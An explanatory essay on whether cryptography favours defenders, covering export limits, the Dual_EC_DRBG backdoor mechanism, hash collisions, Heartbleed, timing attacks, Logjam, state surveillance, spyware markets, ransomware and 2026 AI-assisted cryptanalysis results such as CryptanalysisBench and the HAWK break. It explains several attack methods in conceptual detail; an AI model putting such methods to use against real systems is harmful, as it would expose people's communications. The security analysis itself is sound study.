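A sound method protects people only if they are allowed to use it and nobody has tampered with the standard. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export products only if they limited the key to about 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit web connection in eight days with about 120 workstations. A machine as fast as the one EFF built three years later could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

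The government also wanted access to domestic communications, and in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a warrant could combine the halves. The chip sent a data field with each call to identify the key police would need, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking the field. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could find a fake field that passed the check after about 65,000 tries, and so have strong encryption that the police could not break. Few people bought the chip anyway, and according to AI Frontiers, free encryption software gave them an alternative.

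After Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and copies spread abroad, federal investigators spent three years deciding whether to charge him with illegal export. They dropped the case in 1996. His supporters had meanwhile published the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and people in Europe scanned it back into computers. Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program, and a district court and later an appeals panel ruled that source code is protected speech. American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption.

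Once the mathematics was public, the government probably couldn't have kept strong encryption from determined experts. But most people use whatever encryption comes with their phone or browser, and a government can do a lot to restrict that by pressuring a few companies. In February 2025, for example, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new users in Britain after the government demanded access. The export limits also did damage long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still get millions of web servers to use 512-bit "export" RSA keys, which anyone could factor with about $100 of rented computing.

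Dual_EC_DRBG was a more direct kind of interference. It was a random-number generator that NIST standardized in 2006, with the NSA's help. Encryption software uses such generators to pick keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can predict the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. At each step it does the following:

1. It replaces s with the x-coordinate of the point sP.
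2. It computes the point sQ and outputs all but 16 bits of its x-coordinate.

Suppose someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. They see one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next value of s, so anyone who knows sP can predict every number the generator will produce from then on. Working out e from P and Q would mean solving a discrete logarithm problem, but whoever picks the points can choose Q and e first and then compute P as eQ.

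The NSA supplied the elliptic curve points used in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006, without explaining where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described a possible back door through which anyone who knew a secret number relating the points could predict the generator's output. NIST left the generator in place. In 2013 news organizations reported from Snowden's files that the NSA had worked to weaken standards. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in RSA's software. NIST dropped the generator in 2014. Nobody outside the NSA knows for certain that the agency had the secret number, but the episode is hard to explain otherwise.

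Other attackers could use the same trick. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and outside researchers worked out that intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with their own in 2012. Open review had allowed outsiders to spot the flaw within a year, but it did not get the flaw removed because the institution that ran the standard ignored their warnings.

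### How long does it take to retire a broken method?

Users were slow to give up the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 after both started to fail. A digital signature covers only a message's hash, so an attacker who finds two messages with the same hash, called a collision, can get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other. Unless someone finds a shortcut, finding a collision in an n-bit hash should take about 2^(n/2) attempts, for the same reason as with points on an elliptic curve. That is 2^64 attempts for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

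| Method | Published | Clear warning | Public practical attack | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1976 | 1998 | NIST withdrew it in 2005 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 | Browsers began rejecting it in 2011, but some networks still used it in 2024 |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | Browsers rejected it in 2017, and NIST wants it gone by the end of 2030 |

Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's main component in 1996 and advised people to replace MD5, but most did not. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced collisions in the full function, and in 2008 researchers used 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to make a fake certificate authority that every major browser trusted. Certificate authorities confirm websites' identities, so its holder could have impersonated any secure site. Flame, a piece of spying software discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass itself off as a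 Windows update. In July 2024 researchers published a practical attack on RADIUS, a widely used system for logging in to networks. The attack worked because RADIUS still relied on MD5.

The replacement of SHA-1 went better. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find a collision in about 2^69 steps, which was still too many to carry out but far fewer than the 2^80 needed for a brute-force search. The major browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in early 2017, twelve years after that warning and only weeks before researchers from Google and a Dutch institute published the first collision in February, which had taken about 2^63 steps.

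These cases fit NIST's estimate, quoted by AI Frontiers, that integrating a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years. Hurst (2026) gives another example in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The US government told its agencies to add signatures to their internet domain records by December 2009 and set a deadline for submitting their plans to do so. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains without signed records.

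Slow replacement can give attackers a lasting advantage even if good methods always exist. AI Frontiers argues that if attacks on particular algorithms became frequent enough, public-key encryption might be unusable in practice, because people would always be relying on an algorithm that had already been broken. MD5 and SHA-1 weakened gradually and in public, which gave defenders about a decade of warning, but SIKE's users would have had none.

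### Harvest now, decrypt later

Attackers can collect encrypted data before anyone finds a weakness in the encryption and keep it until they can read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA (2026) warned in December that adversaries are already doing this. The NSA's predecessors did much the same with the Venona cables.

As with DES, replacing the method does not protect messages an attacker has already recorded. Nor does it protect a stolen backup, because the owner can re-encrypt the original but not the thief's copy.

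The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem in a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years until the new method is in place, and z the number of years until attackers can break the old one. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

A hospital that must keep its records secret for 25 years and needs five years to switch encryption methods is relying on its old method for another 30 years. If it expects an attack that breaks the old method in 15 years, it should have switched already.

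The number of recorded messages an attacker can read depends on the resources needed to break each key. Modern web connections normally use a new key each time, so an attacker has to break them one by one. At ten days per key, as one of the 2026 quantum estimates suggests, a machine could open about 36 connections a year, which would be worthwhile only for carefully chosen targets. A mathematical shortcut that runs on ordinary computers could require far fewer resources per key.

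Signatures are different because an attacker can't go back and use a forged one to fool a browser that checked a website's identity last year. Companies have therefore tended to replace the methods for agreeing on keys first and leave signatures until later, assuming they would have warning before large quantum computers arrived. Hurst notes that an attack that runs on ordinary computers would upset this plan, since someone could start impersonating servers and signing fake software updates without a quantum computer. Adding a new, safe signing key also isn't enough, because any device that still trusts the old one remains exposed.

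### The post-quantum deadlines

Governments had set deadlines before December 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order which, according to Matishak and Martin, gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. The most valuable and sensitive systems have to switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which seems to refer only to the earliest of these dates. Otto also reports that new purchases for US national security systems must be quantum-resistant from January 1, 2027. Britain's government cybersecurity center wants organizations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most important migration work by January 1, 2031.

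On December 2, after AI companies had privately reported new weaknesses, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to migrate "as soon as possible", as Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported. Several organizations then changed their own dates:

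- **Anthropic and OpenAI** had planned to finish migrating their systems "several years out". They now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier, Anthropic announced on December 5.
- In April, Cloudflare (2026) was aiming to be fully post-quantum by 2029. On December 3, Cloudflare (2026) moved the target to 2027.
- Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a very common 256-bit elliptic curve, on March 15, 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) warns that anyone who visits a site with a certificate from such an authority after that date will see a full-page warning.
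- Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, hopes to offer post-quantum ones in early February 2027. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) gives no firm date, because the timing also depends on browsers and others.

Certificate authorities can meet Chrome's March deadline without adopting post-quantum cryptography, by switching to a larger elliptic curve or to RSA. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA also suggests larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. Let's Encrypt already uses 384-bit curves for its authority keys and now recommends them to websites. Larger keys would help if the new weaknesses resemble Rainbow's, where an attack reduced the security margin, but they would be nearly useless against a weakness like SIKE's.

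### How much of the web has switched?

By early December 2026, 73 percent of non-bot connections to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key agreement, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share had been just over 65 percent in April. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019 and switched the feature on for all its customers' sites in 2022, so this part of the migration has gone much faster than the retirement of MD5. A few browser makers and network companies control both ends of most web connections and can upgrade hundreds of millions of people without asking them to do anything.

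Most of these connections use a hybrid, in which the browser and server agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine them into one key. This adds about two kilobytes per connection. An attacker has to break both methods, so the connection is still protected if ML-KEM turns out to be the weaker one. Anthropic published new attacks on lattice problems just before the December announcements, but Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that they would take longer than the life of the galaxy and require quantum computers that don't exist.

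The 73 percent covers only connections from browsers to Cloudflare, which may then fetch the page from the site's own server over a connection with older protection. All of those connections still use older signatures to prove that the site is genuine.

Post-quantum signatures are harder to introduce because of their size. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the usual elliptic-curve signature, and a browser has to check several each time it connects. iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構* reported in June that Let's Encrypt had estimated that simply replacing today's signatures could push the opening exchange with a website past 10 kilobytes, which would slow some connections and make others fail.

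Browsers and certificate authorities plan to get around this with another of Ralph Merkle's ideas, the hash tree. The authority hashes its certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole batch. It signs only that last hash, which browsers download in advance. A website proves that its certificate belongs to the batch by sending one neighboring hash for each level of the tree. In iThome's example, a 736-byte proof replaces 7,260 bytes of signatures. The proof has room for 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, enough for a batch of 2^23 (about 8.4 million) certificates.

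GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare wants to be ready to issue such certificates by the end of March 2027, but it still needs Chrome's approval before the browser will trust them. Cloudflare's end-of-year deadline covers only its own products and infrastructure, so websites and browsers outside its control can take longer.

Equipment with built-in keys will probably take longest to move to new cryptographic methods. Many devices check that their basic software is genuine with a key or algorithm fixed in the hardware, and the NSA warns that these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Some equipment that governments buy now will still be running in twenty years. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its software. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

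## How do well-funded attackers get at encrypted data anyway?

Even the best algorithm protects data only while the data is encrypted and the equipment works as designed. As Schneier puts it, "math has no agency; it can't actually secure anything." Programmers have to turn the math into software, which depends on a computer, an operating system and a network, and is used by people who make mistakes. An attacker who can't break AES can look for a weakness in any of these, so the claim that cryptography came to favor defenders is much harder to defend if judged by who ends up with the data.

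### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the makers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypted connections for much of the web, announced a bug that became known as Heartbleed. A computer can check that the one it is connected to is still there by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender includes the message's length, which OpenSSL failed to check. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to those bytes in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key.

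*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that 24 to 55 percent of popular sites with encrypted connections were vulnerable to Heartbleed, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited. The bug had been in released software for two years. Traffic recorded at four sites showed no sign that anyone had exploited it before the announcement, but attempts to do so began within a day afterward.

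The biggest sites installed the fix within 48 hours. But the fix could not make a leaked key secret again, so a careful operator also needed a new key and certificate. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10 percent replaced their certificates in the next month, and 14 percent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Longer keys would not have helped, because a server can leak a key of any length.

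### Timing and power use

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can work out a private key by timing the computer that uses it. In Diffie–Hellman and RSA, the computer raises a number to a secret power. A simple program works through the exponent one bit at a time, squaring at every step and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. That multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others.

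Suppose an attacker has recorded many messages, timed the computer's response to each, and worked out the first few bits of the secret exponent. They can repeat the computer's calculation up to that point and predict for which messages the next multiplication would be slow. If those messages took longer overall, the next bit is probably 1. The attacker can detect a wrong guess because later predictions stop matching the measured times. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* reports a test of this on a 256-bit exponent, two bits at a time. With 250 measurements, the right guess fit the measured times better than a wrong one in 88 percent of trials.

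Doubling the length of the exponent only doubles the number of measurements an attacker needs, whereas it would square the number of exponents to try in a brute-force search. As with the Vigenère cipher, the attacker can confirm one piece of the key at a time. Measuring a computer that runs Diffie–Hellman can make this possible, even though the mathematics alone does not.

Defenders can counter this particular leak with little extra computation. The computer multiplies each incoming number by a random one before using the key and cancels out the effect afterward, so the attacker no longer knows which number the key is applied to. In Kocher's version, this adds two squarings and two multiplications to an operation that already takes hundreds. Adding random delays is much less effective, because the attacker can average them out with more measurements.

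Kocher mentioned that power consumption and electromagnetic radiation could also leak information, and he and two colleagues later read keys from the power use of smart cards. In *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*, Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues named these side-channel attacks and demonstrated them against symmetric ciphers, including DES. Symmetric ciphers may be too messy for an elegant mathematical attack, but they can still be vulnerable to someone who can measure the machine running them.

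### Logjam

Diffie–Hellman needs a large public prime. Suitable primes take some effort to find, and reusing them seemed harmless because they were never supposed to be secret, so software makers reused a few standard ones. Most of the work in the best known attack depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and then, with little extra computation, break each connection that uses the same prime. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) write in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that mathematical cryptographers knew this well but that the people building systems mostly did not.

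"Imperfect Forward Secrecy", a 2015 paper, describes an attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange with 512-bit primes, which many websites still accepted because of old American export limits. The preparation took about a week for each prime, after which finding the secret for an individual connection took about 70 seconds. The paper also describes Logjam, a flaw in the web's encryption protocol that let an attacker positioned between a browser and a server trick both into using one of these short primes. Among the million most popular sites, Logjam affected 8.4 percent of those that offered encrypted connections, and 82 percent of the affected sites used the same prime.

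Most servers normally used 1,024-bit primes. Adrian and colleagues estimated that special-purpose hardware that could do the preparation for one such prime a year would cost about $13 million. Their 2015 estimate had been hundreds of millions, and they warn that such extrapolations can easily be off by a factor of ten. Preparing for one prime would let an eavesdropper read connections to 18 percent of the most popular encrypted sites. Preparing for a second would expose connections to 66 percent of virtual private networks, or VPNs, and 26 percent of the servers that administrators log in to remotely.

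About 1.7 million VPN servers of the older type preferred that second prime, so the $13 million comes to less than $8 per server. Each connection would still take one processor core about 30 days, or a thousand cores about 45 minutes. If each server had used its own 1,024-bit prime, the attacker would have had to repeat the whole preparation for each one. With the same key length, an attack that would have been worth using only on a few important targets could be worthwhile against almost anybody because the servers shared a prime.

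Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. Adrian and colleagues recommended moving to elliptic curves, which were the safest option available at the time but are now among the methods under suspicion.

Adrian and colleagues also suspected that the NSA had already carried out the 1,024-bit attack. The agency's cryptologic program had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, so it could easily have paid for the hardware. Leaked documents describe analysts feeding recorded VPN key exchanges into a high-performance computing system, which returned the keys. The system needed a recording of both sides of the exchange, as an attack on Diffie–Hellman would. This is good circumstantial evidence, but they acknowledged that the NSA may have had another method.

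### What Snowden's documents showed

News organizations published the main documents about encryption on September 5, 2013. *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues) described Bullrun, a highly classified program that the NSA built up after losing the public fight over the Clipper chip. The agency used fast computers to break codes, but it also hacked into computers to copy messages before they were encrypted, obtained keys, and persuaded or forced companies to help.

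One part of this effort, the Sigint Enabling Project, worked with technology companies to make their products easier to exploit. ("Sigint" means signals intelligence, or intercepted communications.) *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and Greenwald, 2013) put its budget for that year at $254.9 million, more than twelve times the cost of Prism, the better-known program for collecting data from internet companies. The NSA wanted to insert weaknesses that it alone would know about. It had found ways into some of the chips that businesses and governments used for encryption, and The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) reported that the agency had targeted the two leading ones. The NSA had also shaped the standard for Dual_EC_DRBG.

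Britain's GCHQ ran a parallel program. By 2010 the agency was decrypting VPN traffic for 30 targets, and it hoped to reach 300 by 2015. It had also set up a team to recruit and run secret agents in the telecommunications industry.

The agencies had not defeated all encryption. When Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, released a program for encrypting phone calls, NSA analysts shared the news in an email titled "This can't be good." GCHQ warned in 2010 that its interception would lose value as encryption spread. But according to a briefing from the same year, the agencies could now exploit vast amounts of encrypted data that they had been throwing away. The published documents don't explain how, but Logjam's 1,024-bit attack is one possibility.

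In June 2013, Snowden told *Guardian* readers that properly implemented strong encryption was "one of the few things that you can rely on." He added that the security of the computers at each end was so weak that the NSA could often find a way around the encryption. CERIAS's *Just sayin* reproduces his answers.

His opinion deserves some weight because he had trusted encryption with his own safety. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Encryption Works* (2013) used his encrypted contacts with journalists as a lesson for other reporters. But Ball and colleagues note that he was apparently not among the few contractors cleared for Bullrun. He had seen documents about the program, but he probably didn't know everything it could do.

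### Keys, court orders and metadata

An attacker who has the key can read encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. The NSA kept a database of keys for commercial products, which let it decrypt many messages automatically. If a key was missing, a separate service tried to get it. Independent cryptographers told Ball and colleagues that the agency had probably stolen many of the keys from companies' servers. To hide how it got keys, the NSA shared decrypted messages with other agencies only if the key could plausibly have been obtained legally.

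A government can also order a company to cooperate. In the summer of 2013, American officials demanded the private key of Lavabit, an encrypted email service that Snowden had used. The key would have exposed the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 customers, and the founder shut the company down. Microsoft, which had far more to lose by shutting down, gave the NSA access to Outlook email before it was encrypted, and said it was complying with lawful demands.

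End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, reduces what a company can hand over. The company can usually still hand over metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. The first document published from Snowden's leak was a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon give the NSA its customers' call records every day, without the content of the calls. Metadata can be enough for serious decisions. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata."

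Hiding metadata takes far more resources than encrypting content, because a network has to know where to deliver a message. Tor hides who is talking to whom by sending traffic through several relays, which slows it down. An alternative discussed in Light Blue Touchpaper splits the work among several independent parties but needs a lot of computation. Defenders therefore lack the extreme advantage in protecting metadata that they have in protecting a message's contents, where a slightly longer key adds far more work for the attacker than for the defender.

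### Spyware and its price

Spyware can bypass even perfect end-to-end encryption by reading messages on the phone. The best-known example is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO over an attack on about 1,400 of its users' phones. The attackers had exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature that let them install Pegasus even if the target didn't answer the call. WhatsApp's encryption still worked correctly, but Pegasus could read whatever the phone's owner could.

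These attacks usually chain together several flaws that the phone's maker doesn't know about. In October 2025 Apple wrote that such chains cost millions of dollars to develop and that attackers used them against very few people. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million for researchers who report a comparable chain, and bonuses can raise the total above $5 million.

Some brokers offer millions of dollars for flaws that they resell to governments. ForkLog reported in 2026 that the broker Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone that needs no action by the owner, and up to $5 million for Android. A few years earlier, a rival's top offer was about $2.5 million. SecurityWeek reported that a third broker had offered $20 million, explaining that better defenses had made it harder to take over a phone with a single flaw.

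An advertised price doesn't show that a sale took place, though, and brokers have reason to seek attention. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks such offers among the weakest evidence of prices. Its better-documented figures include the $61 million total that Mexico paid NSO and $900,000 for access to an iPhone that had belonged to a gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino attack. Devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, are easier targets. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that brokers pay far less for flaws in them.

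Reusing an exploit chain lowers the cost per victim. A $7 million chain costs $140,000 per victim if used against 50 people, and $1,400 if used against 5,000. But each use gives someone another chance to capture and report the attack, and the phone maker can then fix the flaws. Attackers therefore tend to use expensive spyware on a few valuable targets, at least while it is new.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the use of an older kit of 23 iPhone exploits. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. By that summer a suspected Russian espionage group had planted it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals in China were using it on many fake financial and gambling sites to steal cryptocurrency from visitors. How the kit changed hands is not publicly known. In March 2026 SecurityWeek reported the discovery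 of a second such kit.

Coruna did not work on phones with the latest software. Apple had fixed the most recent of the browser flaws Coruna exploited in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw anyone using the kit. Breaking into an up-to-date iPhone may still cost millions, but once an attack has leaked, using it on phones that haven't been updated costs very little per victim.

### Can the police still listen?

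Police agencies have much less money for such methods than intelligence agencies, and their records better show how much encryption has hindered ordinary investigators. In 2013, American officials encountered encryption in 41 wiretaps and failed to read the messages in nine, according to International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%*. In 2024 they failed in 533 of 608, or about 88 percent, and the rate rose to about 93 percent in 2025.

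Zuckerman Spaeder's figure of 4 failures in 2015 is too low. The Washington Times (2016) reports 11 failures among the same 13 encrypted wiretaps, and the lower figure seems to leave out failures in wiretaps that state judges authorized. So the failure rate was already high in 2015, and the number of encrypted wiretaps grew more than the failure rate afterward.

FBI official Amy Hess argued in 2015 that even these statistics understate the problem, because agents who expect a suspect to use encryption don't bother to seek a wiretap. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) questioned this claim because officials could not say how often this happened. Later numbers fit Hess's explanation. Judges authorized 4,148 wiretaps in 2015, according to Paganini's *Government wiretaps* (2016), and 1,735 in 2025. In 2025 alone, federal authorizations fell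 32 percent and state authorizations fell 14 percent, according to U.S. Courts.

Encryption is probably only one reason for this decline. Investigators can now get location records, cloud backups and the contents of seized phones, and they may learn more from these than they would have from a wiretap.

### Did attackers lose access or change their methods?

Attackers may have gone around encryption because they could not break the mathematics behind it. The NSA probably would not have spent $250 million a year on making products exploitable if it could already read everything that crossed its cable taps. Going around encryption also costs more per person. Someone who can break the encryption on a cable can read everyone's traffic and decide later what is interesting, while spyware has to infect each phone separately. If so, encryption ended cheap mass surveillance of message contents, even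 though it cannot protect a dissident whom a government is determined to watch.

The other reading is that total access did not fall, so the attackers' advantage moved to another layer. Kocher told Ball and colleagues in 2013 that intelligence agencies had always worried about "going dark" but were living in "the golden age of spying." Since then, the official number of targets has risen under Section 702 of the US surveillance law, which lets the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives about 129,000 targets for 2017. In April 2026 ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, announced that the number had increased again in 2025, as it had in earlier reports.

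The number of targets does not show how much the agencies could read, and a government might need more targets because each one yields less. An agency could also read a smaller share of all communications and still learn more about the average person than it ever did from wiretaps, because people now send far more messages than they did in 1990 and carry a device that records where they go and whom they know.

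The first reading better explains why prices for attacks on current phones have risen, why police fail to read most of the encrypted messages they intercept, and why GCHQ expected encryption to reduce what it could collect. But it tends to exaggerate how completely the agencies gave up on mathematical attacks. Adrian and colleagues point out that the 2013 budget request raised spending on one program for codebreaking computers to $247 million, nearly as much as the Sigint Enabling Project received. The second reading is right that better ciphers alone did not make people hard to spy on. Companies still hold much of their customers' data, and any cheap way into phones would bring back large-scale surveillance without anyone breaking a cipher. AI systems that find software flaws could provide such a way in.

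### Ransomware

Cryptography also protects attackers' secrets. The criminals who used Coruna encrypted their stolen data with AES, which also protects banks. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded to the Snowden stories by arguing that terrorists, cybercriminals and human traffickers also use codes, and that its agencies would be failing at their job if they did not try to break those codes.

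Ransomware attackers go further and use encryption themselves. Their software encrypts a victim's files, and they demand payment for the key. An early version from 1989 used symmetric encryption, and experts who examined the program could work out how to recover the files. Modern ransomware uses public-key cryptography. The program contains only the criminals' public key, which it uses to encrypt the symmetric keys that encrypted the files. Examining the program no longer helps, because the private key needed to reverse this stays on the criminals' computers. Without it, the victim would have to break the encryption, which is as infeasible for them as for any other codebreaker.

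Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $814 million in ransom payments in 2024, down from $1.25 billion the year before. Payments are only a small part of the damage. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to get into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom, but the attack cost the company about $3.1 billion that year, and many pharmacies and doctors could not get paid for weeks.

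Ransomware victims and police fight back with the same methods that intelligence agencies use. Researchers sometimes find a mistake in the criminals' code and release a free tool that recovers the files. In July 2022 the FBI secretly broke into the network of the Hive ransomware gang. Over the next six months it gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims, sparing them about $130 million in ransom demands.

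Hive held the secret keys, so in the cryptographic sense it was the defender and the FBI was the attacker. Whether the public benefits when defenders have the advantage depends on who holds the keys and what they do with them. A stronger cipher better protects the records a hospital encrypts, but it also makes records encrypted by a gang harder to recover. The hospital's best protection against the gang is a backup that the gang can't reach, which doesn't depend on cryptography.

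## What has AI-assisted cryptanalysis broken so far?

Attackers bypassed encryption because, for decades, hardly anyone found a practical way to break the mathematics behind it. In 2026, AI systems began to produce attacks on that mathematics. None of the published attacks lets anyone read ordinary internet traffic, but one led the designers of a candidate US standard to withdraw it within a day.

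### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can break real cryptographic methods. Three of its eight authors work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models tested. The benchmark has 191 tasks, each about one method, and nearly all the methods come from four NIST contests.

In each task, the model gets the method's source code and limited time. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only requests a real attacker might be able to make, such as encrypting a chosen message. The model must write a program that recovers the key, forges a message or achieves another defined goal, and the testers then run it against fresh keys. In tasks where random guessing would succeed half the time, the program must succeed at least 17 times out of 20, which guessing would achieve in about one in a thousand sets of 20.

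Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the methods, but almost none of the other 142 had a published one. The testers used these 142 at full strength and in up to three weakened versions, with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

| Model | Known breaks reproduced (of 49) | Other methods broken in any version (of 142) | Broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |
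| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |

Few of the breaks in the last column came from flawed designs. Between them, the models broke 14 different methods at full strength. Ten of those attacks exploited programming errors in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in a specification. Only the attacks on SpoC and KINDI exploited flaws in the design, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had found either attack before.

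SpoC, designed for small devices, encrypts messages and detects tampering. It starts with an internal state that includes the key and repeatedly scrambles that state with a public, reversible procedure. If the message and its accompanying data are both empty, the 128-bit version skips the first scrambling. An attacker can request encryptions of an empty message and a single-block message, combine the results to get the whole state after one scrambling, then run the procedure backward to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently, using the same two requests.

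KINDI is a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys. In most such methods, the recipient encrypts the decrypted result again and rejects the message if the new ciphertext differs from the one received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time and gave a proof that it was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could produce any given key. The proof is wrong because an attacker can alter a ciphertext slightly without changing the key it produces. The recipient's reactions to altered ciphertexts reveal information about the private key, which Mythos 5 used to recover it.

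Neither method became a standard, so nobody has to replace anything. The attacks matter as evidence that the models can do more than recall published work. Further evidence comes from AIMer, a Korean signature method, because the paper with the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack applies when someone uses one secret with many public settings. The simpler of the two published versions needs about 109 settings. Mythos 5 and an older model, Opus 4.7, succeeded with 25 by canceling terms between pairs of equations, but no model found the more powerful version that was the paper's main contribution.

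### HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes what happens when researchers give a model much more time and money. HAWK, a lattice-based signature method, had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of NIST's contest for additional signatures. Its public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and its private key holds the information needed to undo the disguise.

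A lattice is a grid of points, and it can have symmetries. If someone turns a sheet of square graph paper by 90 degrees around a grid point, every grid point lands on a grid point. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could use a certain kind of unobvious symmetry in HAWK's lattice if they could find it efficiently, but they did not know whether anyone could. Claude Mythos Preview found one, which lets an attacker search for the private key much faster, although the search still takes exponential time.

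For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to find a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers had published that version as a challenge for codebreakers and never proposed it for real use. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack recovered working signing keys from two challenge public keys in a few hours on one server. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys about twice as long to regain their intended security. Longer keys would have removed most of the reason to choose HAWK, since its main attraction was its efficiency.

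The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and made it work.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. Another team had attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method and help from GPT-5.6, so the discovery did not depend on a single model or on luck.

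Matthew Green, who reviewed the results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It used well-known tools that human reviewers had not applied as thoroughly.

### Reduced versions of AES and other ciphers

The July attack on AES covers seven of AES-128's ten rounds. Like the attack on double DES, it looks for matches in a huge table of stored intermediate results. In the best earlier version, from 2013, one stage tried 256 possible values and looked up each one. Mythos designed a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 version, depending on how one measures the running time.

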